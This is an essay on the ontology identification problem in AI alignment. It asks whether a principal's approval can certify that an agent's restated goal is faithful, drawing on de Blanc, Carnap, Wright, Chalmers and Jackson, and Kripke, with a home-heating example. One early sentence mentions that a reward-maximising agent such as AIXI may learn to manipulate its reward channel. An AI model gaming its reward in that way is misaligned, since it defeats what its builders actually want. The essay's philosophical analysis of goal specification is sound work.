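# Whether a principal's endorsement can certify that an AI's translated goal is faithful

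## What it means to translate a goal and ask its owner to approve

An artificial agent with a goal needs a model of the world that includes the things the goal is about. Computer scientists call such a model an ontology, meaning the set of things, properties and relations that a system uses to represent its surroundings. (Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, as Pärnpuu (2016) notes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.) Whoever gives the agent a goal has to state it in terms of some ontology, and an agent that learns may later replace that ontology with a better one. The old statement may then refer to things that the new ontology does not contain, and someone or something has to restate it.

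The agent's restatement of its goal is a translation, and the person or group that gave the agent the goal is the principal. A translation is faithful if it expresses the goal the principal originally gave, not just a goal the principal also likes. One proposed check is to show the principal the translation and ask whether it is still the same goal. An endorsement, or approval, is the principal's actual judgment that the translation is acceptable as a statement of the goal. An endorsement might raise the probability that a translation is faithful, but to certify the translation it would have to settle that the translation is faithful.

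Fidelity matters because, as Pärnpuu argues, people build an agent to bring something about and want it to keep doing so after it has learned more than they knew. Designers who let a system choose its own goals have less to preserve, although Pärnpuu thinks that even their systems would need some way to carry a goal from one model to the next.

### De Blanc's ontological crises

Peter de Blanc gave the first formal treatment of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He treats a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state in the agent's ontology, with higher numbers for better states. Programmers can write such a function by hand only if they understand the ontology, so they would start the agent with a model they designed. An agent that could never replace that model would not be very powerful, and de Blanc asks what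 happens when it does.

Suppose the agent first models the world with classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function takes that movement as its input. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all. If it doesn't, the utility function has no input, and the agent cannot plan until it has another way to rank outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

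One way to avoid translating a goal is to define it in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

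De Blanc therefore looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a state of the old one, O₀. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and uses its utility. If U is the utility function on O₀, then the combination U∘φ is a utility function on O₁. De Blanc lets φ be uncertain, so a new state may, for example, correspond to either of two old states with probability 0.5 each. The agent then averages the old utilities.

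In his worked example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc wrote both models as matrices and had a program search for the best φ and a second map from the old model to the new. The table gives the best result of ten runs. Its last column shows the same map applied to the goal of standing on the third of the four squares, which de Blanc did not consider.

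| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the goal de Blanc set, the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

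De Blanc's standard for a good map is mostly structural and ignores the labels on the states. Two models are isomorphic if their states match one to one and behave in the same way. If the two ontologies are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly so, φ should be as near to one as possible. He measures nearness by how well each model can simulate the other. Suppose we translate a state in the new model into the old one, predict there what a step to the right will do, and translate the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program adds up the differences, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest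 total.

De Blanc then compares the answer with his intuition. He had said beforehand that the right end of the corridor seemed the most plausible place to stand, though at a stretch one might argue for the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. The answer agrees with the intuition he favoured, and he accepts it. The person who set the goal never approves anything, unless de Blanc's own intuition counts as that person's. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would be too slow for large ontologies.

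The last column of the table suggests why someone might want to consult the principal. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" pick out the same square in the four-square corridor but different squares in the five-square corridor. There, the map gives the square next to the right end a score of 1 and the third square from the left about half that. A principal who wanted the agent three squares from the left-hand door would get the wrong result. Improving the search would not help, because neither model contains the principal's reason for choosing that square, though the principal may well remember it.

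### The diamond example

The best-known illustration of the problem is an agent that makes diamond. The fullest version is in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain AI alignment. The goal is deliberately precise: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers in the story know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent's model represents a carbon atom as a basic object with the type number 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.

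The agent then learns nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects, and nothing in it has type 6. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains that the system could then find no carbon in any outcome the new model allows, and so be indifferent between all of them. Its behavior would then depend on the tiny probability it still gives to worlds in which fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere undetected. The Arbital entry also describes an agent that can consider only atomic hypotheses. Its simplest explanation of the nuclear evidence is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera, so the agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

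The remedy looks obvious to a human. A carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, so the goal should now count those. The Arbital entry calls this step utility rebinding but offers no general formula for it. The difficulty can also arise without a revolution in physics, because when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its goal also has to be restated in new terms.

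Even the obvious remedy leaves open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. The programmers did not know about neutrons when they stated the goal, so they can hardly have meant to include carbon-14 or to leave it out. The entry compares this to the case of chimpanzees. Once people understand minds as assemblies of parts, they have to decide how far their concern for persons extends to a creature with only some of those parts. Whoever redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. If that is right, several translations of a goal may fit everything the principal ever said or thought, and faithfulness would rule out some translations without selecting a single one.

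The entry calls querying the programmers an "obvious thought" but objects that the agent's concept of a programmer also belongs to the old ontology. If the agent defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields, it can't identify the people it was supposed to consult. A reader who commented on the entry argued that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could find the programmers again under the new theory. He thought the difficulty was an artefact of a toy example that tempts people to write the world model by hand, though he allowed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem. His point about the programmers seems right for any agent that learned its concepts from experience, and asking for approval makes sense only for an agent that can still identify its principal.

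An agent that has identified its principal must still work out what to ask. Soares wants a system to query its operators when their training examples leave some aspect of an outcome undecided, but he describes how this could go wrong. The system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. Only after the programmers have lost interest would it ask whether the happy people it is meant to produce need brains.

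### A house to keep warm

In a hypothetical example, a homeowner tells an AI system that controls the heating to "keep the house warm". The system models the house as volumes of air with sensors in them, so it restates the goal as "hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above". It shows this to the owner, who approves it.

The two goals agree on most days but sometimes differ, because people do not sense air temperature directly. In *Thermal comfort*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive lists six factors that determine whether people feel comfortable: air temperature, radiant heat, air movement, humidity, clothing and how hard they are working. It warns employers that air temperature alone is not a valid indicator of comfort. The guidance is about workplaces, but the same factors apply at home.

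Suppose the mean is 21 °C but cold air is coming in under the back door. According to HSE, people are particularly sensitive to small air movements in cool surroundings. Anyone sitting in the draught is cold, so the system has met the restated goal but not the original one. On a bright winter afternoon, the air may be only 18 °C, but sun through the windows and a hot stove keep everyone comfortable, since radiant heat has more effect than air temperature on how hot a place feels. The system still burns more fuel because it hasn't met the restated goal. Because of the phrase "or above", even a house at 35 °C meets that goal.

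De Blanc's temperature example looks similar but poses a different difficulty. His agent has to find temperature again in a new physics, and science often supplies a bridge law for this, a principle that ties a term of one theory to a term of another. Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as an example and expects such cases to be the easiest to solve. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, likewise use the temperature of a gas as their standard example of a concept guaranteed to translate between agents under certain conditions. But no bridge law ties a homeowner's word "warm" to the mean air temperature. The system has replaced a loose everyday concept with a measurable one that usually goes along with it.

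### What the owner may mean by "yes"

The homeowner's yes could express any of three judgments, and the system would record the same word for each.

Approval could mean "this is what I asked for". This is the only one of the three judgments in which the owner claims that the translation is faithful. The claim is about what the owner wanted when giving the instruction, and it can be false even if it is sincere. An owner who was not thinking about draughts may look at "21 °C", recognize it as a familiar thermostat setting, and agree that this was the idea.

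The owner's approval could mean "this will do". The owner may know that warmth and air temperature differ, but judge that the difference will seldom matter in a house with new windows and no stove. That judgment can be correct even if the translation is unfaithful. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one call for a similar judgment. HSE relies on a similar answer when it advises employers that a simple way to estimate thermal comfort is to ask workers whether they are satisfied. A worker who says yes reports being satisfied without expressing a view on what "comfortable" means.

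The owner's approval could also mean "I now want this instead", perhaps because the owner has seen the fuel bills or likes having a number to check. This is a new instruction, which the owner is entitled to give, and it gives the system good reason to hold the air at 21 °C from then on. That reason would be just as good if the translation had been poor.

When the draught comes and the owner complains of the cold, what the owner got wrong, if anything, depends on what they meant by approving. If they meant "this is what I asked for", they were mistaken about the original goal. If they meant "this will serve", they made a forecast about the house that turned out wrong. If they meant "I now want this instead", they need not have been wrong about anything, and may just want to change the instruction again.

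People often cannot say which of these they mean. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, loses her faith, and then, out of ordinary decency, keeps helping them. He counts this as the same goal held for a new reason. We could equally say that she dropped one goal, obeying God, and adopted another that calls for the same acts. If she said that helping the poor is still what she set out to do, her answer would not show which description is right.

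A principal who approves a translated goal may have good grounds for saying "this will work for me", and has the authority to say "I now want this instead". Whether their approval can certify that the translation is faithful depends on whether those grounds or that authority can also establish that "this is what I asked for" is true.

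## Carnap's test for a replacement concept, and what it leaves open

Rudolf Carnap proposed a standard for the kind of judgment an owner makes when approving a restated goal because it is good enough. He described it in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). The book is about concepts such as confirmation and probability, which scientists understand well enough for everyday purposes but seldom define. Carnap wanted to replace them with exact concepts, a procedure he called explication. The inexact concept is the explicandum, and its exact replacement is the explicatum.

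### Two steps and four requirements

An explicator begins by clarifying the old concept. Nobody can define an inexact concept exactly, but Carnap thinks this makes the clarification more important. The explicator can give examples of uses they want to include and exclude, along with an informal explanation. For "salt", they might say they mean the stuff people keep in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. This only states the problem, and an explication would be "sodium chloride". Carnap complains that philosophers who ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" often start answering before they have clarified the question.

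He also gives a test of whether the clarification has succeeded. A listener understands a speaker's term well enough for practical purposes if the listener can correctly predict how the speaker would interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases.

The explicator then introduces the new concept by laying down explicit rules for its use, for example in a definition. The new concept has to meet four requirements, each to a sufficient degree:

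- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum. Carnap does not ask for a close match and allows considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using the explicatum are exact and give it a place in a well-constructed system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps people to state general laws, or theorems if the concept belongs to logic.
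- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example of fish shows how far he lets a replacement concept differ from the original. The everyday word once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so it covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls "piscis", that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills. In his view, the zoologists changed the rules of the language because of facts about animals, but they did not discover that people had been wrong to call whales fish. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals, but they preferred piscis because the animals it covers have more in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

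### From "warmer" to temperature

Carnap uses heat as a more detailed example of the requirements. In the everyday sense, one thing is warmer than another if it feels warmer to the skin. Temperature is a number people read off a thermometer.

For temperature to be similar enough to warmth, x must have the higher temperature in most cases where x feels warmer than y. Carnap deliberately says "most" because the two sometimes disagree. A moderately heated room may feel warmer to someone coming in from the cold than to the same person coming from an overheated room, even if the thermometer shows the same temperature both times or a slightly lower one on the visit from outdoors. Carnap does not count this against temperature. He argues that people have become used to preferring the scientific concept wherever the two disagree, so they now say that they thought the room was warmer but were mistaken.

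Things that feel equally warm don't always have the same temperature, either, because some differences are too small to feel. A scale that ignored those differences would be closer to the everyday concept, but Carnap thinks it would be less simple and very inconvenient. It would also be hard to keep consistent, because a bath can feel the same as a slightly hotter one, and that one the same as a third that is hotter still, while the first and third feel different.

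Scientists use the concept of temperature mainly because it is fruitful. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume. Carnap thinks that if scientists could measure temperature but had found no important laws that contain it, they would reject it as unfruitful and keep only a scientific version of "warmer".

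Carnap's remark about people's changed habits matters for anyone who later asks for their approval. Once people use "warmer" to mean "higher in temperature", the heated room looks like a mistake about warmth rather than a disagreement between two concepts. But before thermometers, a person who came in from the cold and called the room warmer was right about how it felt, and the word meant nothing more. Someone who consults only present-day speakers will tend to underestimate how far temperature departs from the concept it replaced.

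### Satisfactory, not right

Carnap contrasts explication with a problem such as finding the product of 3 and 5, where both the question and the answer are exact. An explicator has to give an exact answer to an inexact question, so Carnap concludes that nobody can decide exactly whether a proposed explicatum is right or wrong. He adds that the question makes no good sense, because it has no clear answer. People can still ask how satisfactory an explicatum is and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

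Carnap had already taken a similar view of whole languages in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), where he held that whoever constructs a language for science may choose its rules freely, and that the choice is a practical one about what suits certain purposes. According to the *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, no explicandum has a single correct explicatum, and different explicata of one concept can coexist for different purposes.

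"Satisfactory" can still be a strict verdict when the purposes are definite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes W. V. Quine's example of the ordered pair (x, y). Mathematicians need only that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, (x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}, meets this condition. It also makes the set {x} a member of the pair, which nobody would have expected of pairs before. Mathematicians ignore this by-product, and they don't have to claim that the definition is what people always meant by an ordered pair.

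### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication does not solve the problems that usually trouble philosophers. Schroeder and Preston (2019) point out in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* that he accepted replacing an everyday concept for the purposes of science. His objection concerned people puzzled by a concept that is also used outside science. He thought that offering them an exact scientific concept would "change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs over the mysteries of the human heart.

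Pinder argues that Strawson's critique is subtler than these remarks suggest. One of its premises is that the kinds of concept people use depend on their purposes. People plead in court, judge one another's characters and describe how things look and feel. Scientists use language for a narrower range of purposes, so a concept designed for science cannot serve all the purposes of an everyday one. Strawson applied this to Carnap's own example. If the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, is it really neither? A physicist who reports that the object is at 30 °C has not answered that question.

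Carnap replied that there is no sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts. Schroeder and Preston report that he also thought people often deceive themselves when they believe they know how to use everyday concepts. In his view, if ordinary usage leads to paradoxes, something is wrong with the usage, and a more exact language can remove the problem. He compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is crude but useful for many jobs. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses them of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

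Schroeder and Preston answer that people can know how to use a word without being able to explain what it means. A homeowner who cannot define "warm" may still use the word correctly, and a philosopher's trouble defining it is not evidence that the homeowner is confused. This seems right, and it limits what Carnap's reply can show. The reply works best when people have no stake in the old concept, as the bacteriologist has no stake in the knife.

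### Carrying the result back

In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) supports Carnap's method but finds his reply to Strawson insufficient. Maher argues that the bacteriologist escapes criticism because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas a person with a question about an ordinary concept is more like someone who wants to learn how to use the knife. Explication helps this person only if a result about the new concept also applies to the original question. The explicator must also understand the explicandum well to tell whether the explicatum is similar enough to serve the same purposes.

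Suppose someone wants to know whether an ordinary sentence S is true. An explicator writes a counterpart, S′, in the new concepts and finds out whether S′ is true. Maher concedes that this does not settle whether S is true, but he thinks it can help in three ways. Trying to write S′ often shows that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concepts have matched the old ones in other cases, there is reason to expect a match here too. And the explicator can translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound.

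Maher's example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when someone finds a thing that is both F and G. Trying to state this claim exactly shows that its truth depends on what else is known, which Nicod had not specified. Maher took the case with no background evidence, defined an exact concept of confirmation, and proved that the counterpart of Nicod's claim is false. He had also argued that his concept matches the ordinary one in other cases, and he showed that the proof makes intuitive sense in ordinary terms. He concludes that he has a good argument against Nicod's claim, though not a proof that it is false.

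Schroeder and Preston doubt that results about the new concept apply to the old one in this way. If the new concept differs considerably from the old one, a proof about it does not help with the original question. If the new concept hardly differs, they see no point in introducing it. Where the old concept is too indeterminate to yield an answer, success in other cases cannot supply one.

They are right about indeterminate cases, but their dilemma leaves out cases where the old concept determines an answer that nobody has worked out yet. A thermometer reading is good evidence of which of two baths would feel warmer, even if nobody has put a hand in either. Similarly, if a restated goal has matched the original in the cases a principal has considered, that is some reason to expect a match in other cases where the original goal also determines an answer.

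### Fruitfulness first or similarity first

According to the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, how similar an explicatum must be to the original concept depends on what the explicator wants to achieve. As Pinder reports the distinction, someone who wants better concepts for science puts fruitfulness first and makes the new concept as similar to the old one as fruitfulness allows. Someone who wants to clarify an unclear concept puts similarity first and makes the new concept only as fruitful as similarity allows. Schupbach attributes the first approach to Carnap and the second to a 1952 paper by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim.

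These priorities lead to different replacements for "warmer". Anyone who puts fruitfulness first will choose temperature, while anyone who puts similarity first will want a measure that agrees with people's sensations in the heated room, which would have to account for where each person has just been. Such a measure would appear in few laws of physics, but for a homeowner who asks for a warm house, it might work better than temperature.

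Putting similarity first is clearly the better policy for translating a goal, but it makes the judge's work harder because, as Strawson pointed out, nobody can establish the similarity without an accurate description of how the old concept works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the resulting challenge of why people need an explicatum if they can grasp the explicandum exactly. For goals, a good answer is that an agent that has given up its old ontology needs a new statement of its goal, however well everyone understood the old one.

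### When the new concept states a goal

Carnap designed his criteria for concepts that people use in theories. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that people also re-engineer concepts for other purposes, and that these activities have the same structure as explication but different criteria of success. Translating a goal seems to be one of these activities. Carnap's test of clarification, for example, still applies. Before an AI restates "warm", it should be able to predict how the principal would use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. But Carnap's criteria for the new concept transfer less easily.

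Scientists who adopt a new concept use it themselves, so they notice if it disappoints and can drop it. Carnap says psychologists have sometimes done this with quantities that they could measure exactly but that turned out to figure in no laws. When an AI restates a goal, the AI uses the new concept, but the principal bears the results. The AI may find the concept very fruitful for predicting events and making plans. But a concept can be excellent for predicting the world and poor for stating what someone wants from it, as Strawson's premise about purposes would lead us to expect. "Satisfactory" therefore has to mean satisfactory for the principal, and the concept's fruitfulness should count only as far as it helps the AI do what the principal wants.

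The by-products of a replacement concept matter more in an agent's goal than in mathematics. Mathematicians can ignore the odd features of Kuratowski's pairs because nothing they care about depends on them. An agent acts on the whole of its restated goal, including features the principal never thought about.

Explication also permits changes that a faithful translation does not. Suppose the owner of a bay tells an agent to protect the fish in it, using "fish" in the older sense that includes whales and seals. The agent learns zoology and restates the goal as protecting piscis, which excludes them. This replacement meets Carnap's criteria well, since piscis is exact, fruitful and similar enough to the old concept for zoology. But the translation is unfaithful, because it leaves out the seals, which the owner clearly asked the agent to protect.

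According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explicator may decide cases that the old concept left open and may also reverse cases that it clearly settled. A faithful translation can probably decide open cases, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because any exact restatement of an inexact goal has to decide some of them. It cannot reverse settled cases merely because the new concept works better, though some later accounts of what it takes to stay on the same topic would allow more change. A principal who prefers the improved goal can adopt it as a new instruction.

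Another difference from Carnap's case is that the principal may understand only one of the two concepts being compared. A zoologist who replaces "fish" with piscis knows both the everyday language and the new definition, and so can compare the two concepts directly, as Maher requires. Maher also argues that an explicatum needs no further clarification once it has explicit rules for its use. But an AI may have learned a concept without any rules that it could write down, and if it does write down rules, the principal may not understand the terms in them. The AI might also understand its own concept perfectly but the principal's poorly, in which case neither of them could compare the two directly.

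If the principal understands the restated goal well enough to foresee what the agent will do with it, Carnap's standard supports the verdict that the restatement is satisfactory for the principal's purposes. That verdict gives the principal a reason to let the agent proceed, but it covers only the purposes the principal had in mind. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, requires only that an explicatum serve some of the purposes of the concept it replaces. The owner of the bay may be satisfied with piscis because they were thinking about trawlers, and may not have considered seal hunters.

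Meeting this standard does not show that the restated goal is the same as the original. Two faithful translations can differ only over cases that the original left open, but two satisfactory concepts can also differ over cases that it settled. Piscis, which excludes seals, is satisfactory for zoology, while a wider concept that includes whales and seals might be satisfactory for managing a bay. Seals were plainly fish in the old sense, so Piscis is satisfactory without being faithful. This would not have troubled Carnap, who did not think that explications could be right.

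The gap can widen if an agent revises its ontology repeatedly. Suppose it restates its goal ten times, and each version agrees with the one before in 95 percent of a fixed set of cases. A principal might reasonably find each step satisfactory. But if each step changes a different 5 percent, the tenth version will agree with the original in only half of the cases. The principal could catch this by also comparing each version with the original, if they still remember what the original meant.

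## Whether approval makes a translation faithful or only indicates that it is

Suppose the homeowner reads "hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above" and says sincerely, "Yes, that's what I asked for." The owner may be reporting something that was already true, like someone who says that a parcel weighs two kilos. The approval is then evidence that the translation is faithful, and it could be mistaken. Alternatively, the approval may make the translation faithful, just as a chair closes a meeting by declaring it closed, in which case the system would need no further check.

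Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a question of this kind. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* points out, they disagree about which fact explains the other. Similarly, even if an owner approved all the faithful translations and no others, we could still ask whether the approval makes them faithful or the owner approves them because they are faithful.

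An owner who always judged faithfulness correctly would be just as useful to the system as one whose approval made translations faithful. But someone would have to establish that the first owner was never wrong, whereas approval that makes a translation faithful is guaranteed to be reliable and needs no testing. Whether approval can make a translation faithful depends on what fixes the content of the original goal, and philosophers disagree about that.

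### Verdicts that make themselves true

The philosopher Crispin Wright has the most developed account of when people's judgments determine the facts they are about. He begins with color. His formula, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is:

If conditions C obtain, then x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red.

For color, the conditions are ordinary ones. The surface is nearby, still and in good light. The observer has normal eyesight, is paying attention, understands the word "red" and does not doubt that the conditions hold. Wright says that judgments made under such conditions determine which things are red if the formula passes four tests:

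- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true just by reflecting on it.
- The conditions have definite content. "Whatever it takes to judge correctly" would make the formula true of any subject at all.
- The conditions do not assume any facts about which things are red.
- Nothing else explains better why the formula passes the other tests.

Pain fails the last test. People are always right about whether they are in pain, but this is because they are directly aware of it, not because judging that they are in pain puts them in pain. Wright thinks red passes all four tests.

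Shape fails this test. An observer has to look at a surface from several angles to judge whether it is square, so the conditions for judging must include that its shape does not change in the meantime, which assumes a fact about its shape. Wright suggests that several observers could look at once. But their judgment would still be wrong if it conflicted with measurement, since a surface is square if its sides and angles measure equal. People learn from experience that careful looking usually agrees with measurement, and nobody could work this out from the concept "square".

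The owner's judgment that a room feels warm is rather like a judgment of color, but the judgment that "21 °C or above" is what they asked for is more like a judgment of shape. It is true only if the restated goal agrees with the original in the draughty kitchen, on the sunny afternoon and in every other situation that the original settles. The owner could check these situations one at a time, as a builder might measure each corner of a floor that looks square. If the results conflicted with the owner's first impression, they would override it. No one can tell just by reflecting on the word "faithful" that an owner's overall impression will match the results of these checks. By Wright's tests, then, approval of a restated goal seems to track its faithfulness rather than determine it.

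A defender of approval could instead argue that the owner has the last word on whether a translation matches what they intended by "warm", because people normally have the last word on what they intend. Wright extends his account to intention and meaning for this reason. But people can know what they intend under one description without recognizing it under another. A tourist may be certain that she intends to visit the oldest church in the city but wrong about which church that is. Similarly, the owner can be certain of wanting a warm house but wrong about whether a house at 21 °C is warm.

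### Verdicts given enough information

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson describe a better-informed kind of verdict in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), a paper about whether physics could explain consciousness. They hold that a person who has a concept and reasons well can say what it applies to, given enough information, even if nobody can define it.

Chalmers and Jackson use knowledge as an example. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The belief Smith inferred is true and he has good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge. Readers can see this without a definition of knowledge, and philosophers have tried for decades without finding one that everyone accepts. Chalmers and Jackson call conditionals of the form "if the facts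 are like this, the concept applies to these things" application conditionals, and think that people can know many of them by reflection alone.

The homeowner cannot define "warm" either. But if told that the air is at 21 °C, that a cold draught is coming under the back door and that everyone on the sofa is shivering, they can say that the house isn't warm. The owner's verdicts on such descriptions would probably capture the goal better than any short formula. A translation would be faithful if it agreed with those verdicts wherever the owner gave a definite answer. By this standard, "21 °C or above" is unfaithful because it counts this house as warm. The owner did approve it, but without the relevant information.

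These verdicts are highly idealized, because Chalmers and Jackson set aside the limits of human memory, attention and reasoning. They imagine a person with a machine that stores a complete physical description of the world, does the necessary calculations and shows what any region looks and feels like. The owner of a heating system, by contrast, has only one sentence on a screen to judge from.

Even ideal verdicts have limits. Chalmers and Jackson allow that some concepts have no definite application in situations that differ too much from what people assume about the world. An agent that adopts a radically new ontology may well have discovered such a situation.

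Two people can also use the same name with different application conditionals. In one example, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knows only that it is the object her husband is looking for. Similarly, if a couple ask for a warm house, one may mean a house that feels warm and the other may mean whatever their heating engineer recommends. Given full information, they would then reach different verdicts, and approval from one would not show what the other had asked for.

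*Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises an objection to the machine. To get from a microphysical description to a verdict about everyday things, a person needs principles that link the two levels, and the paper argues that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without trivializing their position. Whether or not this defeats their argument about physics, it points to a difficulty for approval. An owner given a list of air molecules' positions could not say whether the kitchen was warm until someone turned the list into a description of a draught. That person is already translating between ontologies, and if they get it wrong, the owner will soundly judge a situation that isn't the real one.

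### When the world helps fix what a word means

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what a person means can depend on facts they do not know. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same sensations and made the same remarks about "water", but Putnam held that they were talking about different substances. Saul Kripke defended a similar view of names and of words for natural kinds. On his view, people identify heat by the sensations it causes, but they are picking out molecular motion, which would exist even if nobody could feel it. As Pinder summarizes this tradition, the content of a concept is the essence of whatever has the right causal and historical connection to people's uses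 of it.

It is unclear how far this view applies to "warm". Pinder suggests that people may use the word both to track an objective quality of things and to report how they feel to us. If the owner meant only the physical quality, they might be wrong to complain about the draught, since the air could be exactly as warm as they asked. But most people who ask for a warm house care how it feels, so the view is more convincing for another instruction the owner might give.

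Suppose the owner also tells the system to keep carbon monoxide out of the bedrooms. Carbon monoxide has no smell, but the owner thinks it is the nasty smell that comes from a faulty boiler. The system proposes to open the vents whenever an odour sensor detects fumes, and the owner approves. The owner's instruction refers to the gas that chemists and boiler engineers call carbon monoxide, so the translation is unfaithful even though the approval is sincere. The owner might also reject a faithful translation, such as a limit on the gas's concentration, because it would set off an alarm when the air smelled fresh.

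Chalmers and Jackson argue that Kripke's conclusions are compatible with their own. People who have the concept of water can work out that if the stuff in our lakes had turned out to be XYZ, water would have been XYZ. Similarly, the homeowner would presumably change their verdict on learning that carbon monoxide is odourless and that engineers use the term for a particular gas. The homeowner's actual approval was mistaken whether we emphasize the world's contribution to meaning, as Putnam and Kripke do, or what people can work out once they know about the world, as Chalmers and Jackson do.

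### When several translations fit

W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit". The linguist can make any of these fit everything the speaker says and does by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one of them the correct translation.

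In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presents a related problem that he found in Wittgenstein's later work. In his example, someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit both functions, and the sceptic challenges them to say what fact about the person shows that they meant addition.

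Wright (2012) agrees with Kripke that Wittgenstein in effect invented a new philosophical problem. In his early work, Wright described it as a problem about investigation-independence, the idea that a statement's meaning and the facts together settle whether it is true, however anyone is inclined to judge. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, describes the natural picture of meaning as contractual, in that someone who learns what a word means takes on an obligation to use it in certain ways whenever the occasion arises.

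The idea of a faithful translation relies on a request already covering cases the owner has not considered. An owner who asks in October for a warm house seems to have asked for one that will not be draughty in January, even if they have not thought about draughts. But a sceptic could say that by "warm" the owner meant "quarm". On days at least as mild as the coldest the owner has lived through, a house is quarm if it is comfortable. On colder days, it is quarm if its mean air temperature is 21 °C, even if it is draughty. Everything the owner has said about warmth fits both words. The owner may protest that they never meant anything so silly, but the sceptic will ask what earlier fact makes that true.

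Even if there is no fact about what the owner meant, and so nothing for the owner to get right, the answer Kripke finds in Wittgenstein does not let the owner settle the meaning by decision. Roughly, people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with the community's. If an owner used "warm" in a wildly different way from everyone else, approving of that use would not make it correct.

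Alternatively, "this is what I meant" might express the owner's attitude to the translation instead of stating a fact. Wright (1984) describes David Hume's similar view of moral judgments, that they project people's feelings onto the world instead of reporting moral facts. The owner's approval then could not be false, but it also could not certify that the translation was faithful, because there would be no fact for it to settle.

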